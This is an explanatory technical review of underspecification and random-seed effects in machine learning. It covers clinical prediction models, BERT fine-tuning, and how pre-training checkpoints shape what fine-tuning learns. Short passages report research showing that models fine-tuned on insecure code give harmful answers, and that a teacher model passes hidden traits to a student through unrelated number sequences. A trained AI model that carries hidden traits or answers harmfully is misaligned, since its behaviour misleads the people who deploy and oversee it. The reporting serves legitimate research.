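A few disagreements between the features may not be enough to settle the weights in practice. Suppose half of the patients are over 80, the features disagree in one patient out of 100, equally often in each direction, and the outcome always follows age. Only the weights (1, 0) now fit the data perfectly. But if both features are on the same scale, gradient descent corrects the sum of the weights about 200 times as fast as the difference between them, so a run that stops early keeps most of its initial difference.

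The error would barely lower the test score. A model with weights 0.2 and 0.8 gives a risk of 20% to the over-80s without medications, who all die, and 80% to the younger patients with many medications, who all survive. Its AUROC is still 0.9999, because the only pairs it ranks wrongly combine one patient from each of these groups, and they make up one pair in 10,000.

### Retinal images, skin images and kidney injury

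D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in real pipelines by changing details that should not matter, chiefly the random seed. They then compared how much the models varied on the ordinary test with how much they varied on a stress test, which measures some behaviour that the ordinary test leaves undetermined. Three of their studies concern medical predictions about individual patients.

The first pipeline detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained it ten times with different seeds and tested the models on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, report that AUROC varied more on the new camera than the ordinary test suggested. Their charts give this spread as a multiple of the spread on the ordinary test, so they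 don't show how many patients the differences would affect. D'Amour and colleagues also compared the calibration of two of the models and found it nearly identical on the familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one. If a clinic bought such a camera, a reported risk of 30% could mean something different from before, and the size of the change would depend on the seed.

In the second study, they trained a classifier of common skin conditions ten times and compared accuracy across skin types. Overall accuracy was stable from seed to seed, but accuracy within some skin types varied more. This evidence is somewhat weaker than the retinal result for two reasons. Trained laypeople estimated the skin types from photographs, so some of those labels may be wrong. Accuracy in a small subgroup also varies more than overall accuracy because the subgroup contains fewer images.

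The third study is the closest to models built on hospital notes. It used health records to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. A model can use what these records show about the patient's body or what they reflect about how the hospital works, including when staff order tests and which ones they choose. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 recurrent networks, which read a patient's record in time order, using five seeds for each of three designs. They then shifted the time of day in the test data, and in a further test also restricted the laboratory results to a basic set.

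They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many true cases a model catches and how many of its alarms are correct. On the ordinary test, the 15 models scored between 34.59% and 36.61%. They also scored the models separately by time of day, and the spread between models in those scores grew as they altered the records:

| Test records | Spread between models, in percentage points |
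|---|---|
| Unaltered | About 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Time of day shifted | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| Time of day shifted, laboratory results restricted | 1.6 to 2.0 |

The overall range of two points is not comparable with the last row, because it measures the spread differently from the rows of the table. Within the table, the spread grew modestly, by between a third and four fifths, and some of that increase may come from the three network designs rather than the seeds. Alarm decisions for individual patients also changed, and which ones changed depended on the seed.

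D'Amour and colleagues also found that they could remove the timestamp from the inputs without any loss of performance. Because a model can be equally accurate without the timestamp, reliance on it is a case of underspecification, not structural failure. Developers who looked only at the ordinary test score would have had no reason to remove the timestamp.

The same work found seed effects in models that predict disease from genetic data and, in an experiment with BERT, in how far predictions relied on gender. The seed also adds uncertainty to comparisons between published models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) added seed variance to a statistical test for medical-imaging models. In simulations, this change raised the evidence needed to call one model better than another.

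### Whether more data or a larger model removes the problem

More training data leaves less room for conflicting models only if it includes patients whose features disagree, or varies in some other way that makes the wrong rule harder to learn. In the two-feature example, a million more patients whose features agree would not change any row of the first table. Researchers often assume that a larger training set is enough. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer risk, used smaller training sets as a stand-in for greater underspecification.

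*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) provides evidence for the second possibility. It describes models trained on sequences that followed abstract rules. Each token always appeared in the same role, so a model could succeed by learning either the rules or the role of each token. When the test reversed the roles, models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but models trained with larger vocabularies passed, even though each token's role had never changed during their training. One likely reason is that, as the vocabulary grows, a single rule becomes easier to learn than a separate role for each token.

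In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recogniser with six random seeds on 460 hours of clear recordings. The error rate varied between seeds by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the same source, but by 8.57 points on a more varied public collection. The seed with the best score on the first test had the worst score on the second.

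They then raised the training data to 960 hours by adding more difficult speech. They had also varied how strongly the system compresses audio, for comparison. The seed had a larger effect than compression on 23 of 30 measures of unequal accuracy between groups of speakers with 460 hours of data, but on only 6 with 960 hours. On their main measure, the gap between ethnic groups, the seed's effect had hardly shrunk, and compression had come to matter more. The difference two single runs would need in order to exceed seed variation on that measure fell only from 0.30 to 0.28. Increasing the quantity alone, from 100 to 460 hours of clear speech, increased the seed spread.

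For larger models, the objection has some support in theory. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, measure the disagreement D between two models as the average squared difference between their predictions. If MSE is mean squared error and f̄ is the average of the two models, then:

D(f₁, f₂) = 2[MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2MSE(f̄)]

Two networks of size n can be joined into one network of size 2n that outputs their average, so the average can't have a lower error than the best network of size 2n. Let Rₙ be the lowest error possible at size n. If both networks have errors close to Rₙ, their disagreement D is at most about 4(Rₙ − R₂ₙ). So when doubling the size would barely reduce the lowest possible error, two networks with errors close to Rₙ must nearly agree.

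However, the models only have to nearly agree on average, over cases from the training distribution. If doubling the size would lower the error from 0.080 to 0.079, the limit on D is 0.004. Two models that differ by 60 percentage points on one patient in 100 and agree on everyone else have a D of 0.0036, which is within that limit. In the original two-feature example, D is zero because the features agree in every patient from that hospital, but the models give the 85-year-old risks of 80% and 20%.

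Lockfisch and colleagues tested the effect of network size on five kinds of medical image, using networks with 5.3 million and 19.5 million parameters. On retinal scans and breast ultrasounds, the larger network was 4.4 points more accurate, and the share of images on which all 50 runs agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points. On blood cells, abdominal scans and X-rays, both accuracy and agreement changed by less than one point. The larger network improved agreement where it also reduced errors. All the tests were in-distribution.

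Larger language models also grow more alike during pre-training, though unevenly. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Late in training, the larger models moved closer together across seeds, while the smallest did not. For rare words, the models ended up further apart than they had been before training began. The study used general text, but clinical notes contain many rare words, and an unusual drug or diagnosis may distinguish one patient from another.

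Seed effects persist at much larger sizes. D'Amour and colleagues found them when fine-tuning an image model pre-trained on 300 million pictures, and Ginjala and colleagues found them in a speech model with eight billion parameters. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small models and saw a sevenfold range in generalization after fine-tuning, despite similar pre-training losses. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned the largest model in this group, which has 35 billion parameters, three times with LoRA, changing only the seed. The spread in scores was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training method in the same study.

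## How pre-training steers what fine-tuning learns

Yang and Park pre-trained 278 models and then altered the checkpoints themselves, which gives the most direct evidence of how a checkpoint influences fine-tuning. They studied representations, the internal numbers a network computes for its input, such as the summary h of an admission note. They argue that pre-training largely settles how a network represents the things in its text and that fine-tuning builds on that representation, so two checkpoints with the same loss can learn different rules from the same data.

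### A world with a known map

Yang and Park used an artificial world so that they would know what a correct representation looks like. The world contained 5,175 cities, which appeared in the text only as codes. The pre-training text consisted of statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities. It never gave the cities' coordinates, so a network had to infer a map from the relations between cities. Yang and Park trained a six-layer network on this text 278 times, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data.

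Fine-tuning then taught the network a new task. Given four cities, the network had to find the angle between the line joining one pair and the line joining the other. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The in-distribution test used new questions of the same kind, while the generalization test mixed cities from both regions. Like the 85-year-old without medications in the two-feature example, the mixed questions combined things that never appeared together in the training data.

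The final pre-training losses were within 5% of each other, and the median in-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning was 0.89, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle, and a network that always gave the most common angle would have scored 0.10. Yang and Park counted a run as generalizing only if it scored above 0.205, and 62 of the 278 runs did.

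Pre-training loss was a poor predictor of performance after fine-tuning. The 27 runs with the lowest losses included two of the 15 best runs, about as many as expected by chance. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point where each first reached the same held-out loss, and accuracy on mixed questions still ranged from 0.078 to 0.453.

To see how much the fine-tuning seed mattered, they took seven of the pre-trained models and fine-tuned each one with 14 seeds:

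| Pre-training run | Lowest accuracy on mixed questions | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.336 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
| 2 | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.228 | 0.347 |
| 4 | 0.139 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| 5 | 0.093 | 0.129 | 0.308 |
| 6 | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
| 7 | 0.066 | 0.084 | 0.098 |

Runs 1 and 2 generalized well with every fine-tuning seed, and runs 6 and 7 generalized poorly with every seed. For runs 3, 4 and 5, whether the model generalized could depend on the seed. The pre-training run accounts for 89.9% of the variance in this grid, but Yang and Park chose the seven runs to cover the whole range of results, which inflates the figure. In a random sample of 43 pre-training runs with ten fine-tuning seeds each, the share was 73.6%. It could be lower still for a clinical classifier, because the fine-tuning seeds in the grid changed only the order of the data, whereas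 a clinical classifier also begins fine-tuning with random weights in its output layer.

Yang and Park recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten seeds. A seed's original score barely predicted how well its starting weights would do with a different data order. Good starting weights therefore did not explain the good runs, and developers have no set of starting weights that they can reuse to get good results.

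### Copying a representation from one run to another

Something that pre-training fixes clearly matters here, but these comparisons can't show that it is the representation. Yang and Park tested that by intervening.

They first gave the network each city's true coordinates. A learned linear layer turned these into 128 numbers, which they added to the network's internal values at the end of the city's code, throughout pre-training and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates, so each city always had the same wrong position. These networks still learned the in-distribution task but scored 0.17 on mixed questions, so the gain came from the correct geometry. All three conditions used a separately written version of the experiment, so their scores are comparable only with one another.

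An injected map shows what a perfect representation can do, but ordinary runs might differ for other reasons. The next intervention therefore copied the representation of one of the best runs into two poor ones. This technique, representation distillation, adds a term to the loss:

L = ‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_good)‖²

Here h₅(x; θ) is the set of numbers that the poor run, with weights θ, computes at its fifth layer for text x. The good run's weights, θ_good, stay fixed. Yang and Park first continued pre-training the poor run on ordinary text with the extra term, which pulled its fifth-layer numbers towards those of the good run. They then trained it on the angle task, keeping the extra term. For comparison, they trained the same poor runs to copy only the good run's outputs, which are its probabilities for each possible next token.

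| What the poor run copied | Poor run A | Poor run B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| Outputs | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Outputs, with five times the weight in the loss | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| Representation | 0.280 | 0.271 |

Before copying, the good and poor runs had the same most probable next token 81% of the time. Copying the outputs raised that to 83% or 84% but did not improve results on the mixed questions. So two models can produce nearly the same text and still differ in what they will learn next.

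Copying the good run's representation closed only part of the gap to that run, which belonged to a group that scored at least 0.40. Much of the gain depended on keeping the extra term during fine-tuning. When Yang and Park dropped it after the first stage, one poor run peaked at 0.20 and fell to 0.13, and the other reached 0.10. When the term was kept, the good run was still supplying information while the poor run learned the task, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point.

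Further training did not always repair gaps left by pre-training. Yang and Park pre-trained some models on text that never related the Americas to the rest of the world. When they later trained these models on the missing statements, accuracy on mixed questions was 0.11, and none of 25 runs exceeded 0.205. Distilling representations from a model that had seen the regions together brought one such model's accuracy to 0.32.

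The main setting is synthetic, but part of the result holds in Pythia, the family of decoders that *PolyPythias* extended to ten seeds. Yang and Park taught these models which city each of 400 invented people lives in and which country each city belongs to. They then tested whether the models could name the country of people for whom training had included only the two separate facts. At 160 million parameters, copying the representation of a strong run raised the weakest run's score from 0.222 to 0.403, compared with 0.256 for a control that kept the weak run close to its own original representation. At 410 million parameters, copying at deep layers beat the control in 22 of 24 comparisons, while copying at shallower layers had little or no effect.

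The result of the copying experiment also held in Pythia, but on an invented task. The 278-run comparison, the crossing of seeds and the injected map all come from the world of cities, where every question has an exact answer. Nobody can write down a patient's true coordinates. Yang and Park also could not identify the property that makes one representation better than another.

### When outputs do carry a trait

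Copying outputs failed between runs with different seeds, but under other conditions a model's outputs can pass on a trait they never mention. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original demonstration, by Cloud and colleagues. They prompted a language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Then they fine-tuned another model, the student, on those sequences, which never mentioned an animal. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too, an effect they called subliminal learning.

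Shared starting weights offer an explanation. Suppose the teacher and the student both begin with weights θ₀, and training moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. Let J hold the slopes of the network's outputs on some unrelated text with respect to each weight. On that text, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference then moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own is:

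Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

If a student model starts from the same weights as its teacher, training it to imitate the teacher on any text moves its weights in the teacher's direction or leaves them unchanged. This is no longer guaranteed if the starting weights differ, because the student's gradients are then different too.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) showed that a trait can pass between models with different bases. Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, and many later papers, including Yang and Park's, state that a trait passes only between models with the same base. Tang, Anand and Paulo gave Pythia teachers a preference for an animal and trained students on the teachers' number sequences. They counted a run as a success if the student named the animal with a higher probability than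 every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base, but it is far stronger with one. However, when the student wrote the text itself and learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, the preference passed between models with different bases about as well as between models with the same base, at least partly through the probabilities of animal names. This is compatible with the failure of output copying in the world of cities, because Tang and colleagues passed on a preference the teacher already expressed, while Yang and Park were trying to pass on the ability to learn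 a later task.

The traits in these experiments were trivial, mostly favourite animals, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's language. Even so, the number-sequence results, like the city results, suggest that the content of the fine-tuning data did not determine what a model learned from it. Sequences that strongly changed a student with the teacher's own base model barely affected most students with a different base, although both bases had the same architecture and were trained on the same text.

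### What a linear probe reads before fine-tuning

Developers would like to know before fine-tuning what a checkpoint will allow a model to learn. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, looked for a sign of this in the checkpoint using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations while the network stays frozen.

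Researchers took relations that language models already know, such as the continent of a place, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, for example "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned a model on the labels of some places, presented as details from a novel, without mentioning continents. After learning that the emblem of Paris is the crab, a model can reliably assign the same emblem to Munich only by using what it already represents about the two cities. Every model learned its fine-tuning examples perfectly, so the relations differed only in the results on held-out places.

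Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how well a probe could recover the original relation. They took the model's activations at the last token of each name, kept the 16 directions in which the names varied most, and rescaled them to equal variance. They then fitted the probe softmax(Wz + b) to the resulting vectors z, using the same form as the output layer of a clinical classifier. The score was the probe's accuracy on names it had not seen, minus the accuracy of always choosing the most frequent answer.

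This score predicted generalization well, with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 across 70 relations in each of 11 models, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Some relations might be easier than others, so Mehri and Schütze controlled for the model's accuracy on the original relation, the number of answers, the number of training examples and how often the names occur in a large collection of web text. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82.

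The model's ability to state the facts mattered less. Its accuracy on the original relation correlated with generalization at 0.63 to 0.74. This correlation fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for the probe's score. A model may correctly answer that Munich is in Europe and still fail to use that fact when it learns something new.

The probe also accounted for some of the fine-tuned models' mistakes. If a model wrongly matched Munich with the zebra, which stood for Asia, Mehri and Schütze checked whether the probe had ranked Asia highly for Munich. The wrong answer was among the probe's top three for 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the errors among the names. For the original model's own top three answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%. The probe's rankings were therefore linked to individual errors, but most errors had some other source.

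These correlations compare relations within one model. They indicate which relations that model will build on, but not whether a checkpoint with a better probe score will generalize better than other checkpoints. Mehri and Schütze also did not alter the representations, so some other property could make a relation both easy to read and easy to extend.

### Neighbouring checkpoints of one run

Pre-training produces a long series of checkpoints, and developers usually publish the last one. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that neighbouring checkpoints can generalize very differently. They studied OLMo 3 and Apertus, two model families with public intermediate checkpoints, using small tests in which a superficial pattern competes with the right answer. One test lists arithmetic questions whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and then asks for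 68 − 60. A model answers 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it does the arithmetic.

On this test, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pre-training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable. A single additional training step hardly changed the model's answers, so the swings must build up over many steps. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

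Earlier research found that training a language model on insecure computer code can lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on the same insecure code and measured how the probability of such answers changed. It rose for some checkpoints and fell slightly for others. A developer who tried only one checkpoint could have concluded that the data are dangerous or that they are harmless, depending on which one it was.

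Wen and colleagues suspect that general and superficial rules compete for the network's limited capacity, and that recent training data determine which prevail. In a preliminary experiment that supports this, they continued pre-training on data chosen to favour either arithmetic or pattern-matching, and performance on the 1, 2, 3 test settled in the intended direction. They conjecture that the fine-tuning result occurs because the necessary representations break down and recover during pre-training, but they did not measure this. Their smaller models often followed the superficial pattern throughout, so the swings may look different in a clinical encoder of 110 million parameters.

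### Selecting a checkpoint with cheap tests

Developers can use some of these measurements to screen checkpoints. Yang and Park compared several on their 278 runs, counting the 15 that scored at least 0.30 on mixed questions as the best:

| Measurement | Requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training loss | Nothing further | The best-scoring tenth contained 2 of the 15 best runs |
| Linear probe for the answer to the new task | Frozen checkpoint and labelled examples | The best-scoring tenth contained 7 of the 15 |
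| In-distribution accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | A fine-tuning run | Correlation with generalization of 0.51 |
| In-distribution accuracy, restrained fine-tuning | A fine-tuning run | Correlation with generalization of 0.67 |

The probe would have missed eight of the 15 best runs, and its lead over the loss could be chance, because both counts are small. Restrained fine-tuning, which penalizes changes to the representation, looks more useful. The penalty stops a poor run from fitting the training examples by reshaping its internal map. In-distribution accuracy then varied from 0.10 to 0.86 instead of clustering near the top, and it distinguished the runs that generalized from the others with an AUROC of 0.95. The method needs no data from outside the training distribution, which would suit a hospital that has only its own records, though the AUROC comes from the cities.

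Wen and colleagues used their pattern tests to select two checkpoints of a full-sized model, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well and one at 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly. They gave both the same further training in mathematics. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After separate general training, the earlier checkpoint scored 53% on resistance to a common way of bypassing safety training, and the later one scored 21%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final checkpoint on these tests.

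That comparison rests on two extremes from one pre-training run, and results also depend on the test. Checkpoints' results on two collections of film reviews correlated at only 0.43, and their results on sentiment and topic classification were almost unrelated. General measures of the complexity of a network's solution were little better as predictors than random numbers. A hospital would therefore have to build its quick test around the behaviour it cares about, such as the model's response to a patient's age.

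Developers routinely record loss on medical text, but a lower loss may not mean higher accuracy. *MedLLM* (2026) describes a small model whose perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, halved during further training on medical text. Its average accuracy on three question sets barely changed, from 29.9% to 30.0%, and the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity was not the most accurate. Accuracy was close to guessing on at least one of the sets, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models. *EvoLM* (2025) found that checkpoints taken partway through a long run did worse than models whose full training run used the same number of tokens.

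### What carries over to clinical text

Researchers have shown parts of this mechanism in clinical language models, but no single experiment has shown the whole sequence. There is good evidence that further pre-training leaves associations about patients in a checkpoint. *Hurtful Words* (2020) used sentences with a missing pronoun to compare SciBERT, a model trained on scientific text, with a version trained further on clinical notes. The preference for one gender was significant in two of eight categories of note for SciBERT and in seven for the clinical version. The preference also shifted towards men, and most of the conditions tested were more common among men in the hospital's discharge summaries.

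There is also causal evidence that a model's representation of a patient influences its clinical predictions. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) located information about a patient's gender in the middle layers of language models. Altering the values there changed predictions such as the patient's risk of depression. They could only partly alter the representation of race because it was more spread out. They made these changes while the models were making predictions, so the work doesn't show how a representation affects later fine-tuning.

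Linear probes also work on clinical records. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) fitted them to six frozen decoders to predict seven categories of diagnosis. Because it did not fine-tune the decoders, it leaves open whether the relations easiest to extract with a probe are those that generalize best after fine-tuning.

The effect of the pre-training seed on clinical text is inferred from studies of general text. *The MultiBERTs* found that most of the variation in a measure of gender bias after fine-tuning came from differences between pre-training runs. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) found that bias scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.60 between runs with different seeds.

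Results are mixed for medical models trained on other kinds of data. *Hypnos* (2026), a model of sleep recordings, had almost identical probe scores across three pre-training seeds. Its score for recognising sleep stages was 0.793, with a standard deviation of 0.0004. Across three seeds, *GlucoPRISM* (2026), a model of glucose measurements, had a standard deviation of 0.15 points in its average score over 14 combinations of task and patient cohort, but 1.56 points within a single combination. With six seeds, the standard deviation of the average rose to 0.53, so three seeds can make a model look more stable than it is. Both studies used conventional scores, which could stay the same even if a model's response to a patient characteristic changed.

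The experiment by van Aken and colleagues covers the last step, from different checkpoints to different behaviour, but without repeated runs it can't separate the effect of the checkpoint from chance. Cross-tuning, which swaps the fine-tuning data between pre-trained models, is another way to trace the origin of a behaviour. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) applied it to cognitive biases in general language models.

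No published study appears to have changed how a clinical checkpoint represents age, fine-tuned it several times and then measured the response to age. So the idea that CORe's extra training made age easier for fine-tuning to use remains a plausible guess. An easy first test would be to train a linear probe for age on each of the three checkpoints before fine-tuning. But how easily age can be read from a checkpoint is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two models fine-tuned from the same BioBERT checkpoint responded differently to age.

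## Repeating the fine-tuning with new random seeds

The two BioBERT models that responded differently to age had learned different tasks, so comparing them can't show how much chance contributes to such differences. To measure that, a developer repeats the fine-tuning with a new random seed and keeps the checkpoint, data and settings the same. Early studies of this kind used BERT and ordinary English sentences.

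### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on held-out examples from MNLI, the collection used for training, ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of these examples.

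They then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows if all its words appear in the other sentence. It fails when subject and object change places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this, the worst model got 0% right and the best got 66.2%. Guessing would give 50%. The table covers the five kinds of pair on which this shortcut gives the wrong answer:

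| How the sentences differ | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase after the subject ("the tourist by the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause ("the author who the judge advised") | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive sentence made active without swapping the nouns | 0% | 1% | 4% |

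All 100 models failed on passive sentences, so retraining with another seed would not have helped. On the other four kinds of sentence, a researcher with a single model could have concluded, depending on the seed, either that BERT ignores sentence structure or that BERT often uses it.

### Separate regions of the loss surface

McCoy and colleagues suspected that training could end at many different sets of weights that fit the data equally well. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested this on the same 100 models. They treated the loss as a landscape in which each position is a set of weights and the height is the loss. To find out whether two models lie in the same valley, they mixed their weights in varying proportions:

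θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

barrier = max over α of { L(θ(α)) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)] }

Here θ_A and θ_B are the weights of the two models, and L is the loss on ordinary MNLI examples. If both models have a loss of 0.45 and a model with the average of their weights has a loss of 0.60, the barrier is at least 0.15, and a region of higher loss separates them. Juneja and colleagues measured the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair of models and used it to group the models.

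Twelve of the 100 models formed a separate cluster. Their mean accuracy on the HANS pairs in the table was 9.6%, compared with 30.1% for the other 88. Their mean accuracy on MNLI was also slightly lower, at 83.9% compared with 84.4%, but a developer with a few models would hardly notice half a point. A developer who trained only five models would also have about an even chance of getting none from the smaller cluster.

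The clusters explain only part of the variation, since accuracy on these HANS pairs still had a standard deviation of 11 points within the larger cluster. Longer training does not reliably move a model out of the smaller cluster. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, some models near the boundary moved to the larger cluster during training, but those near the centre of either cluster settled more firmly into it.

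In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) located where in the network the models differ. They took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on these HANS pairs and joined the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. Joining two models at an early layer barely reduced accuracy on MNLI. Joining a good model to a bad one in the last quarter of the network reduced accuracy a lot, while joining two models from the same group there still had almost no effect. The fine-tuned models thus share most of their processing and diverge near the output.

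Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters of this kind in RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pre-training. When they trained BERT's output layer alone before training the whole network, the clusters largely disappeared, though accuracy on HANS changed only slightly. BioBERT and CORe are derived from BERT and could have similar regions, but neither study tested clinical models.

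### Starting weights or data order

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, gave the output layer's starting weights and the order of the data separate seeds. They fine-tuned the larger BERT, which has 340 million weights, and combined 25 sets of starting weights with 25 data orders on three small tasks, and 15 with 15 on a larger one. That made 2,100 runs. The table gives the standard deviation of the validation score in points on a scale of 100:

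| Task | Training examples | All runs | Runs with the same starting weights | Runs with the same data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 3,700 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2,500 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Grammar | 8,600 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Dodge and colleagues conclude that starting weights and data order contribute about equally. Their table also suggests that the combination of the two matters more than either alone. On the paraphrase task, fixing the starting weights lowers the standard deviation from 6.1 to 5.8, which removes about a tenth of the variance. A team that standardizes one of the two will still see most of the spread.

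Some starting weights did well on several of these tasks. However, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on 13 tasks with five seeds, including the popular 42, and found none that consistently did better than the others.

The seed affects results even when every run starts from the same weights. Ginjala and colleagues began each run of their speech recogniser from the same trained adapter, so the seed changed only data order and dropout. When they switched dropout off, the standard deviation across seeds of the accuracy gap between ethnic groups fell to 78% of its previous value. Data order probably accounts for most of the remaining variation, although they did not control for rounding differences between GPU runs.

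### Runs that fail

Part of the spread in the small tasks came from runs that learned nothing useful. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) defines a failed run as one whose final accuracy is no better than always choosing the most common answer. A developer can detect such a run from its ordinary score if the metric is suitable. On the MIMIC-III mortality task, a model that gives every patient the same low risk has an accuracy of about 89.5%, because that share of patients survive, but an AUROC of 0.5.

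Mosbach and colleagues traced the failures to vanishing gradients. In a failed run, the gradients used to update the lower layers shrink almost to zero, so only the top layers still learn. On a task with two answers, the training loss then stays near 0.69, the loss of a model that gives each answer a probability of 50%.

The failures that earlier work had attributed to small datasets came from too few training steps. Mosbach and colleagues showed this by cutting three datasets to 1,000 examples and fine-tuning with 25 seeds. Three passes through the reduced data produced many more failures, but these almost disappeared when the team trained for as many steps as on the full data. Forgetting what the network learned in pre-training, which others had suggested as the cause, was a result of the failed optimization. Failed runs did forget some of it, but only in the top layers, and they had not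 learned the new task either.

Their remedy makes the early steps smaller and the training longer. BERT's developers used Adam, an optimizer that sets the size of each step from running averages of recent slopes and their squares. Both averages start at zero and are too low at first. Adam's original design corrects for this, but BERT's developers left the correction out. It amounts to changing the learning rate α at step t:

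αₜ = α√(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

Mosbach and colleagues restored Adam's bias correction, which reduces the learning rate early in training. With the usual values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, it multiplies the rate by 0.32 at the first step, 0.15 at the tenth, 0.31 at the hundredth and 0.80 at the thousandth. Without it, the tenth step is more than six times as large. The team also used warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero over the first tenth of training. They kept the peak rate at 0.00002 and made 20 passes through the data instead of three.

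| Task | Standard deviation, original recipe | Standard deviation, new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Paraphrases | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Grammar | 25.6 | 1.8 |

The mean scores rose too. Mosbach and colleagues recommend the extra passes only for small datasets. They saw no such instability in the smaller BERT, which is the size van Aken and colleagues used for their clinical models. All of those models had AUROCs above 0.82, so a failed run cannot explain why BioBERT barely responded to age.

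### Runs that succeed and behave differently

Preventing failed runs does not make models behave the same. Even with the new recipe, runs that reached almost zero training loss differed in their validation scores. When Ginjala and colleagues trained for three passes instead of one, the ordinary error rate did not change, but the standard deviation across seeds of the gap between ethnic groups grew by 20%.

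Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, found a wider range of behaviour in models that detect toxic online posts. They measured fairness by the equalized-odds gap, which compares two groups on the share of true cases a model catches (the true-positive rate, TPR) and on the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake (the false-positive rate, FPR):

gap = max(|TPR₁ − TPR₂|, |FPR₁ − FPR₂|)

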